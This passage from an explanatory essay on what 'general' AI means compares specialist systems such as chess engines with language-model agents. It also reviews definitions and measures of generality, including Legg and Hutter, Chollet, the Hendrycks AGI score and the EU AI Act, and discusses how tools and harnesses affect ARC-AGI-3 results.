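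Kriuk (2026), in the independently published book *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, objects that people still configure the system when they choose a prompt: "The human has been moved, not removed." Someone does still have to specify the task, and a poor description can spoil the result. But that person is now the user, who writes an ordinary sentence after the system is finished. If narrowness means that builders fix the task in advance, this change makes the system less narrow, though it still depends on people.

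### Where specialists still do better

A language model can take up chess from a one-line request, but dedicated programs play it much better. In October 2026, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, estimated ratings from 32 games per model against eight chess programs. They used the scale of Lichess, an online chess site. The expected score of player A against player B, counting a draw as half a win, is

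E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. The last column of the table applies this formula to a game against the median grandmaster.

| Player | Estimated rating | Expected score against the median grandmaster |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 4.5% |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 | 50% |

The estimates are rough because each model played only 32 games, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Chess engines are stronger than grandmasters. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that, as of 19 April 2026, Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method, was rated 3444. Those ratings come from a list for computer programs, so subtracting the Lichess ratings from them would be meaningless.

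Language models have improved quickly at chess. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), only one of the models tested, OpenAI's o3, played better than the average Chess.com user, who had a rating of 611. That test used yet another scale, so it shows only roughly how much the models have improved.

Even a small error rate per move can make a mistake likely over a whole game. Bhaskar and colleagues count a move as a mistake if it lowers the expected win rate by at least 10% compared with Stockfish's choice. On 1,000 positions from human games, Gemini avoided a mistake 89.0% of the time. If its errors were independent, its chance of playing 40 moves without a mistake would be 0.89⁴⁰, or about 1%.

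Search is one reason chess engines make fewer mistakes than language models without a chess tool. Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions per second in its longer searches against Kasparov. AlphaZero examined only about 80,000 per second, because its network directed the search towards promising moves. A language model without a chess tool has to write out the lines it considers in its chain of thought and track the pieces as it goes.

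Narrow systems can also guarantee some of their behavior. AlphaZero sets the probability of every illegal move to zero, using the same kind of mask that constrained decoding applies to tokens. As Silver and colleagues explain, conventional chess programs can consult a precalculated database that gives the best move in every position with six or fewer pieces. The voice assistant has this advantage to a lesser degree, since its developer can test the code for each intent and ensure that only one intent cancels appointments.

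The third reason is that narrow systems need less computation. The version of Leela that Bhaskar and colleagues used has 240 million parameters and plays at a nearly superhuman level without search, so it can choose a move by running a small network once. A language model runs a much larger network for every token of its reasoning.

Bhaskar and colleagues combined the two approaches in QUEEN, a system with about 4 billion parameters that connects Leela's network to a small language model. It reached a rating of 2697 and explains its moves in prose. QUEEN's strength depended on Leela. When the researchers replaced Leela with a written list of the pieces and their squares, the rating at an early stage of training dropped from 1782 to 514, the figure they gave to a model that lost every game. Although QUEEN writes fluently, it is not a general system, because its builders designed and trained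 it for chess.

A general system can also build a narrow one. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) studied chess engines that coding agents had written in many programming languages. The engines' ratings, on the study's own scale, ranged from a few hundred to about 2096 for an engine in Java. A finished engine can search for moves without running the language model again.

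More often, an agent can use a specialist program that already exists. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. In the Virtual Lab, a 2025 project led from Stanford University, language-model agents designed a process for finding nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that might bind to newer variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The agents chose a version of AlphaFold to predict how each nanobody would fit against the viral protein, and combined it with two other specialist programs. AlphaFold could not have chosen the virus or planned the search, and a language model would predict the structures less well. The agent still has to choose the right protein, because AlphaFold will predict a structure even for one that is irrelevant to the problem.

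## What generality means and how it is measured

A language-model assistant can attempt the dentist request, a chess position and a question about tax law, while AlphaZero's chess network can attempt only the chess. People usually call the assistant more general, but they use the word for several properties that don't always occur together. The word is most ambiguous in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a term for AI that would be general in roughly the way people are.

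### Four properties that come apart

- Performance is how well a system does a given task.
- Breadth is the range of tasks on which it reaches a stated standard.
- Learning efficiency is how little practice and built-in knowledge it needs to pick up a new task.
- Autonomy is how far it works without human direction.

AlphaZero's chess network plays extremely well but can do almost nothing else, while Gato could perform hundreds of tasks, many of them with middling results. An average score can hide this difference. Suppose a test has two easy tasks and two hard ones. One system solves both easy tasks, and another solves one easy task and one hard task, so both score 50%. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) proposes a measure of generality that distinguishes them, based on how much a system's results vary among tasks of equal difficulty. The system that solved both easy tasks shows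 no such variation, so it counts as perfectly general. A program that fails every task also counts as perfectly general, so the measure is only useful alongside a performance score.

Breadth doesn't require learning. A voice assistant with 10,000 hand-written intents would be broad, but a developer would have to write each new one. A system can learn efficiently without being broad, like a program that recognises a new handwritten letter after one example but can do nothing else. High performance also doesn't require efficient learning. AlphaZero reached its strength by playing itself millions of times, whereas a person can learn chess in ten games and still play badly.

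In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate autonomy and generality separately, each from 0 to 5. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy, because it drives without human control in most circumstances, and 2 for generality, because it only drives. ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 for autonomy, because a person had to start each task and check the result, and 3 for generality, because it could advise, translate and write code.

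### Performance across all computable environments

The most ambitious definition covers every environment a computer could simulate. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E.

- Υ(π), the Greek capital upsilon, is the universal intelligence of agent π. An agent here is any rule that chooses the next action from the history so far.
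- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The rewards define the goal.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

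Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight, so Legg and Hutter had to favour some, and they chose the simple ones. This follows Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence. In an intelligence test, for example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, but then gives 58. People consider 10 the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler, and under Legg and Hutter's weights, agents that make the same kind of guess score higher.

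Deep Blue earns a high reward in chess, but chess is a complex environment with a tiny weight, and Deep Blue earns little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter therefore rank it below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation. An agent that also looks two steps ahead usually scores higher than the simple learner. In one of their games, the agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a much larger one. Over the whole game, alternating between climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting, but an agent that considers only the next reward never chooses to climb.

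The ranking depends on the weights. Suppose there are only three environments, in which a chess specialist and a generalist earn these invented rewards:

| Environment | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | Weight on machine A | Weight on machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating pattern | 0 | 0.8 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Small maze | 0 | 0.6 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Chess | 1 | 0.1 | 1/32 | 1/2 |

On reference machine A, the shortest descriptions of the three environments take 2, 3 and 5 bits. The specialist scores 1/32, or 0.031, and the generalist scores 0.8/4 + 0.6/8 + 0.1/32 = 0.278. Machine B has the rules of chess built in, so chess takes only 1 bit to describe, while the other two environments take 4 bits each. The specialist now scores 0.5 and the generalist 0.05 + 0.0375 + 0.05 = 0.138, so changing the reference machine reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

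Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank. They suggest allowing only simple reference machines, which would exclude one with chess built in. They expect the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly capable agents, but they had found no elegant way to remove the dependence.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for giving simpler environments more weight. The objection is reasonable, because an environment that takes a long program to describe may still be the one people care about. A dental practice, with its staff, prices and cancellations, is much harder to describe than a repeating pattern.

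Nobody can calculate Υ for a current system, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest approximating it by generating environments at random and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on such an approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and acknowledge that building a practical test is not straightforward. The formula also does not account for how much computation an agent uses. AIXI, Hutter's name for the agent with the highest possible score, considers every computable environment it might be in and cannot run on any computer.

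The definition is still useful for comparing kinds of system. It gives a clear reason to rank a language-model agent above a chess engine, since the agent can exploit simple patterns in many text-based games that the engine cannot take as input. There is no clear reason for people to rank highly under it, though. Legg and Hutter note that much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and that some learning algorithms might score as well as a person.

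### Efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills across a range of tasks, taking into account priors, experience and generalization difficulty. Priors are what the system has before it meets the task, experience is what it then practises on, and generalization difficulty is how far the test differs from that practice. For an assistant that has rescheduled 1,000 dental appointments, the generalization difficulty is low when it reschedules another and much higher when it has to organise a house move.

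*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) puts the idea as a ratio:

efficiency = speed of skill acquisition / (experience + knowledge + structural priors)

Chollet's full version measures these quantities with algorithmic information theory. In practice, the denominator causes most of the difficulty, because the result depends on what counts as experience. After 500 demonstrations, Gato could often do a new block-stacking task that a network trained only on that task almost never managed. Gato was by far the more efficient learner if experience means only those demonstrations, but its advantage shrinks by an unmeasured amount if experience also includes its earlier training on other tasks.

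The same uncertainty affects language models. A model that sorts patients' messages after three examples looks like a very efficient learner, but its training data may have included thousands of similar messages. Commercial developers rarely publish enough about their training data for outsiders to check. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to avoid this problem by testing systems on tasks they could not have prepared for.

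Under this definition, we can infer little about a model's intelligence from a high score on a law exam unless we also know how the model was prepared for it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems easily meet them, while a definition tied to one class of abstract puzzle can end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. These problems are mainly a reason to test systems on more kinds of unfamiliar task, and they don't undermine Chollet's distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire one.

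### Comparing systems with people

Other definitions compare AI systems with people. In 2023, Google DeepMind presented a framework by Morris and colleagues that combines performance with breadth. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes its definition of generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". An Emerging system matches an unskilled person. Competent, Expert and Virtuoso systems reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone.

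Each level has a narrow and a general version. A narrow system does one or more clearly scoped tasks, and a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, is a narrow system at the Virtuoso level. Language models from around 2024 counted as Emerging AGI because they were broad but inconsistent. Many systems fit neither category well, and *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) uses a version of the levels with a "broad" category between the two.

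Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide generality more finely. Below their first grade is a null value for a system that can perform no task.

1. The agent masters one task, such as a single game.
2. It masters a closely related set of tasks, such as board games.
3. It works successfully in several domains that need different cognitive abilities.
4. It works successfully in most domains of human cognitive tasks.
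5. It can do every human cognitive task in all domains.

On this scale, AlphaGo is in the first grade, while ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had tools, are both in the third. The lower grades are easy to apply, but whether a system reaches the fourth depends on how the evaluator counts domains. Suppose a system handles language, mathematics and programming but not vision or hearing. It covers three domains out of five, a majority. If the evaluator splits vision into recognising objects, rotating shapes mentally and finding a path through a maze, the same system covers three out of seven, which is less than half.

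A published list of abilities at least makes such choices visible. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on how people's results on different mental tests correlate. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percentage points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI. The scores below date from October 2025, and companies have released several newer models since.

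| Ability | Example of what a test requires | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain how a war ended | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a fact in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a geometry problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reorder a list after hearing or reading it | 2 | 4 |
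| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Produce known facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spot what is wrong in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Compare two items quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories. One memory test checks whether a system remembers a preference and applies it later without a reminder. For example, if the user mentioned last month that Maya can only drive on Tuesdays, an assistant that passed would look for a Tuesday appointment.

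Hendrycks and colleagues gave the ten abilities equal weight to favour breadth. That choice doesn't affect the total much. GPT-5's score of 57% would fall to 52% (57 points out of 110) if memory storage counted double, and rise to 63% (57 out of 90) if it didn't count at all. The weights within each ability are more surprising. Within reasoning, finding general rules is worth 4 points and planning is worth 1, the same as keeping a musical beat. A system could therefore score 99% without being able to plan a two-week trip, though the definition requires 100%.

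A test based on a theory of human abilities measures basic functions separately, so wide knowledge cannot mask a poor memory. But the theory describes which abilities go together in people, and they may go together differently in machines. A person who can solve university mathematics problems can normally also remember yesterday's conversation, but GPT-5 could do only the mathematics. Evaluators therefore cannot infer an AI system's untested abilities from its tested ones as safely as they can for a person.

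The score also deliberately excludes physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it does not directly predict how much work AI will automate. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, it also leaves open whether a system has to set its own goals or only follow prompts. A complete score would therefore show great breadth but not how autonomous the system was.

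*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing measures miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. It proposes a new taxonomy of cognitive abilities to address these gaps. The lack of human comparisons is a particular problem for Morris and colleagues' levels, because placing a system at the 90th percentile of skilled adults requires testing a suitable group of skilled adults on the same tasks.

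### What a legal definition is for

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition applies however a company puts the model on the market, but it excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

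Lawmakers wrote this definition to determine who has legal duties, so it need not explain intelligence. A company that puts such a model on the EU market must, among other things, document it, give information to developers who build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain that generality matters to a regulator because a general-purpose system can spread the same fault across many sectors, while the failures of a specialised system mostly stay within one.

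A legal definition also has to let companies work out their duties without extensive research, so the Act's introductory text offers a rough guide. Models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, should count as displaying significant generality. GPT-3, which is far larger, clearly meets this description. In self-supervision, the training data provides its own answers, such as the next word of a text. A company can easily look up a model's parameter count, although it measures neither breadth nor performance.

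The legal threshold for a general-purpose model is far below any of the standards for AGI, so a model can meet it while failing most of Hendrycks and colleagues' tests. If the law covered only models that match an educated adult, many widely used models would fall outside the rules.

### Generality depends on the choice of tasks

In January 2026, Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argued that statements about general intelligence have no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks. He writes the generality of agent A as

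G(A) = E[Π(τ, A; B)]

where τ is a task drawn at random from a distribution μ, Π measures how well the agent does that task, and E stands for the average over the distribution. B is a budget that limits computation, memory, practice, time and calls to outside tools. Changing μ, Π or B can change the result without any change to the agent.

Suppose an assistant succeeds at every request to move an appointment and fails at every request to dispute a bill. It scores 0.9 at a practice where 90% of requests are to move appointments and 0.3 at one where 30% are. Each score depends on that practice's mix of requests, so neither is the assistant's true generality.

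Majumdar also defines a stricter measure, the highest score the agent reaches on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the tasks. At the practice where the assistant averages 0.9, this measure is 1 if δ is 10%, because the assistant succeeds on 90% of requests. The measure drops to 0 if δ is 5%. An evaluator measuring reliability therefore has to state both the average and the acceptable failure rate.

Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the task distribution can stop a system from counting as general. Whether this is true of an average score depends on what "small" means. If Π runs from 0 to 1 and 1% of the tasks change, the average can move by at most 0.01, so the system stops counting as general only if its average was already within 0.01 of the pass mark. But if every task changes slightly, for example because users phrase their requests differently, the system may fail all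 of them. This is a serious practical risk, and tests with reworded requests can detect some of it.

Another claim is that no computer procedure can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is an AGI. The proof builds on classical results about what programs can determine about other programs. Those results also rule out a perfect general procedure for finding software bugs, but testing software is still useful. Similarly, an evaluator can estimate G(A) from a sample of tasks, with a margin of error, if the task distribution is clear.

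Defenders of AGI can accept that generality is relative but argue that some distributions matter more than others. Legg and Hutter choose all computable environments weighted by simplicity, while Hendrycks and colleagues choose the abilities of educated adults. Majumdar objects that "human-level" is undefined, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and no standard set of tasks represents them all. This is a problem for the phrase used on its own, but much less so for a published list of tasks with a stated comparison group.

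### Specialised humans and endless lists of tasks

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should give up generality as a goal. They hold that humans seem general only because humans cannot easily see what they are unable to do. Evolution equipped humans for walking, seeing and dealing with one another, which are hard skills to build into machines, but humans are poor at much that evolution did not favour. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is good only by human standards, since ordinary computer programs beat him easily.

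Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory, and that within those limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

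Each side is right about a different distribution of tasks. Humans are extremely specialised if the tasks include every computable problem. If the tasks are the jobs, games and household problems that people meet, a person can learn far more of them than Deep Blue or a Waymo car can. The disagreement is largely about which tasks "general" should cover, and Majumdar would require both sides to say which tasks they mean.

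Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that generality wastes resources. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning algorithm is best for every problem, and reason that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. The energy argument works only if the tasks have little in common. A model that learns to read can use that skill for dental appointments, contracts and recipes without learning it again for each. But sharing one model across tasks can also hurt performance. Gato did worse on Atari games than a network of the same design that trained only on them.

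Their alternative is superhuman adaptable intelligence, which can learn to outperform humans at anything important that humans do and can also learn to do things humans can't. They measure it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks and how wide a range it can learn. This is close to Chollet's approach, and a system that starts without a skill but learns it in an hour gets credit for doing so. The problem of choosing tasks remains, because someone still has to decide which tasks are important and which new ones to test.

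Definitions based on performance have another difficulty, which Goldfeder and colleagues illustrate with OpenAI's charter. The charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The body of work that "most" refers to keeps changing, so evaluators would have to keep adding tests as new kinds of work appear. Some old tests would also lose their relevance, since a task that machines do almost for free may stop being valuable work.

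With an open-ended list of tasks, an evaluator can judge a system's generality only as of a given date. For example, the evaluator can publish the tasks used in October 2026, report the results and add new tasks the following year. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for this by specifying abilities instead of a fixed set of questions, so that testers can use the best tests available at the time. However, two evaluators may choose different tests for the same ability and get different scores.

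### What a claim of generality has to specify

"This assistant is general" becomes a claim that others can check once it includes four things.

- The tasks: which ones the claim covers, how often each occurs, and how the evaluator chose the sample. If the claim is about learning, the tasks must be new to the system, and the evaluator should report what the system trained on.
- The standard: what counts as success, how many failures are acceptable, and who provides the comparison. An average adult, a specialist and the best existing program set very different standards.
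- The resources: how much time, computation, memory and practice the system may use. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts differs from one that solves it on the first.
- The help allowed: which tools the system may call, and what people may do for it. Kriuk counts choosing a prompt, adjusting the training for a task and selecting documents to retrieve as human configuration, so an evaluator should report all three.

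For the dentist's assistant, a complete claim might be that it correctly handled 95 of 100 requests that the evaluator drew at random from the practice's September 2026 messages. A receptionist judged each result by checking the booking and every message sent. For each request, the assistant had five minutes, 20 tool calls and access to the calendar, and could ask the user one question. This claim covers only one kind of work. A claim of wider generality would need the same details for tax questions, chess positions and every other kind of task it includes.

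## Whether access to tools makes a system more general

If an engineer gives the dentist's assistant access to Stockfish, the assistant can beat any grandmaster, although its language model plays chess no better than before. Someone who wants to call the assistant more general as a result could argue as follows:

1. A system's task scope is the range of tasks it can complete with everything it has access to.
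2. Access to a tool adds tasks that the system can complete.
3. Therefore, access to tools makes a system more general.

The conclusion follows only if generality means breadth. Chollet defines generality by how efficiently a system learns, and by that definition an assistant could use tools to perform a thousand new tasks without becoming more general. Even if generality means breadth, both premises are questionable in some cases.

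### A chess engine, a switchboard and an unfamiliar tool

How much Stockfish adds to a language model's abilities depends on the standard for playing chess. A strong model may already be able to finish a legal game without the engine, but if the standard is beating a grandmaster, the engine adds one task. Together, the model and engine can also do a few tasks that neither could do alone, such as finding the move that lost a user's game and explaining the mistake in words. This makes the assistant slightly more general, but it doesn't improve its play at other games such as shogi.

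Suppose a company collects a thousand narrow programs and adds a classifier that sends each request to one of them. If users ask only for those thousand tasks, this system may outscore a language model. Kriuk separates coverage, the variety of tasks a system handles, from autonomy of adaptation, how far it can take on a new task without a person redesigning it. The company's system has only coverage because, like the voice assistant with 10,000 hand-written intents, it needs a programmer for every further task.

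A model that chooses its own calls can do more with the same thousand programs because it can combine them, as the dentist's assistant does when it compares Maya's calendar with the practice's openings. A thousand programs form 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 ordered pairs. Most are useless, but the switchboard can use a useful pair only if a programmer has joined the two programs.

For the third case, suppose a model receives a description of a tool that did not exist during its training, such as a veterinary practice's booking system, and uses it correctly on the first attempt. By the first premise, the model's scope grew when it gained the tool. But the model could already use unfamiliar tools, and it would have done equally well with a garage's booking system. An evaluator who wants to measure that ability has to test the model on new tools, because counting the tools it already has would rank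 the switchboard higher.

Extra tools can also make a system complete fewer tasks. Anand and Chattaraj compared success on the same tasks with and without trap tools, which were designed to mislead the model. With all six types of trap present, Qwen3-8B's success rate fell by 48 percentage points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 29. When the researchers planted only the traps selected for each task, GPT-5.2's rate fell by 11 points, while the two Anthropic models showed no significant change. Ordinary catalogues aren't designed to mislead, but they also contain outdated and overlapping tools. The second premise therefore holds only for a model that can tell which tools to use.

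### Can a collection of narrow services be general?

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that narrow systems can add up to a general one, contrary to what the switchboard suggests. He described "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each do a bounded task. The collection could cover everything people want done, without any single agent that does it all. Similarly, a hospital treats a far wider range of illnesses than any one doctor could.

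Unlike the switchboard, Drexler's collection includes some services that develop new services. When no existing program can handle a request, the collection can build and test one that can. It therefore has some autonomy of adaptation, which makes the objection that it consists of narrow parts much weaker.

A critic can reply that the generality has only moved to whatever decides which services to build and how to combine them. People who make those decisions supply part of the generality, and software that makes them for any request looks rather general itself. Drexler could accept this and still maintain that developing services can be divided among several systems, none of which pursues long-term goals of its own. The two sides would then agree on the breadth of the whole and disagree about how its parts are organised.

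### Where the system ends

All of this assumes that we know what belongs to the system. Philosophers have a similar dispute about people. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed what is now called the parity principle. It says that if something outside the head does work that we would readily call thinking had it happened inside, it is part of the person's thinking. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto's notebook plays the same role as Inga's memory.

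They do not extend this to every object a person uses. Otto always has the notebook with him, finds things in it easily, trusts what it contains, and wrote the entries because he had accepted them as true. A notes file that a model writes and a harness reloads on every run meets most of these conditions, but a page from a web search does not, because the model has no good reason to trust it automatically.

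People credit AlphaZero with its chess victories, although its search program was outside the neural network, but they would hesitate to credit a language model with a game in which it merely copied Stockfish's moves. One difference is that DeepMind built AlphaZero's network and search to work together, while Stockfish would play just as well without the language model.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that being closely connected to a thinking process does not make something part of it. Evaluators can leave this question open if they state what they count as part of the system. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) does this by fixing the observations and actions that each environment offers. Its tests include Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks. If an experimenter adds an action that runs commands directly, the result is treated as a different environment, even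 though the task is the same. Comparisons between agents keep the environment fixed, so a change in the interface cannot be mistaken for an improvement in the agent.

### Skill supplied by the builder

Chollet's complaint that developers can raise a system's skill by adding training data applies equally to tools. Suppose a programmer spends a year writing a `plan_wedding` tool that contains everything a good wedding planner knows. An assistant that calls the tool will plan good weddings, but most of the credit belongs to the programmer. Although the assistant's scope has grown, its success with weddings is not evidence that it could manage a funeral or a house move.

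The ARC Prize Foundation wrote the rules of its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with this objection in mind. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes a set of small, unfamiliar games on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo and a click, and must work out without instructions how each game behaves and what counts as winning. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition.

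The score rewards solving a game in few moves. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI system takes a, the level's score is

S = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 1. A system that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system could run a long simulation between moves without lowering its score.

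The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. A typical person may therefore do much worse. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public set.

Before release, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The first result rules out an inability to read the grid or enter moves as the reason for the model's initial 0.0%. The improvement came from human strategy in the harness, which did not help in the other game. Because these two games were selected, they show how uneven the benefit can be but not how large it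 is on average.

The foundation therefore excluded harnesses made for the benchmark from its official scores. Builders can still submit results to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where most scores are self-reported. ARC Prize built its own entry, the "Human Intelligence Harness", to contain as much human intelligence as possible, and it scores 95.3% on the public games. ARC Prize also adapted an existing harness, OpenClaw, to the games and gave it memory and code execution. It scored 5.2% in May 2026.

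By July, several other entries had scored close to 100%, but high scores on the public games need careful interpretation. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) also reports near-perfect scores, from agents that write code to model each game. It warns that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games became public, so their training data may include the games. Hiding the benchmark's name does not fully solve this, since a model may recognise a game from how it looks or behaves. The paper concludes that a test of generality would need the private games and other kinds of interactive task.

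The objection about the builder's skill is weaker when the system writes its own tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes runs in a harness called PRO-LONG, which gave OpenAI's model a sandbox for running code. In a maze game, Astra wrote a program to find its way around, then added others for combat, moving patrols, and checking its predictions against the screen. The builders had supplied no maze tool, only a general means of making tools, which is a modest version of Drexler's services that develop services. ARC Prize cautions that the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so these runs measure the model and its tools together.

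*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) lets agents revise parts of their own harness during a run, including memory, skills and tools. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, the paper found clear benefits over a fixed harness.

Kriuk complains that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, does not become a decision tree when given a problem that suits one. But a model with a code interpreter can train a decision tree and call it as a tool. This adapts the structure of the whole system to the problem without changing the structure of the network.

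### Tools that cover for a missing ability

Hendrycks and colleagues raise a different worry, which they call "capability contortions". A system uses a strength in one area to make up for a serious weakness in another, and observers mistake the result for general ability.

One example from Hendrycks and colleagues is a long context window used in place of long-term memory. Because the model cannot store what it has learned, developers put a whole codebase or months of correspondence in front of it each time. This is expensive and can overload the model's attention, and the researchers expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Another example is search, which makes up for a model's unreliable recall of its training data and also hides the lack of a memory that grows with private experience.

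A user may not care whether the assistant stores a fact in its network or in a file. If it finds "Maya can only drive on Tuesdays" in a notes file and books a Tuesday, the appointment is as good as if the fact had been stored in the network. Many competent people could not manage without their diaries, and we still consider them competent.

But the notes contain only what the model selected to record. Suppose Maya mentioned in March that her car was going in for repairs, and the assistant left this out because it had no bearing on the task at hand. A search of the notes in October would find nothing, although a person might recall the remark when it became relevant. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that success with tools can be a poor guide to performance under different conditions. An evaluator can check by removing the tool or by asking for something the notes leave out. The researchers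 also recommend publishing the score for each ability beside the total, since a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

### One model, two harnesses

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry notes forward by writing them in its visible replies. In July, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had access to its past moves but not the reasoning behind them, and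 it eventually lost access to its early moves too.

The Provider Adapter uses context features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
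|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

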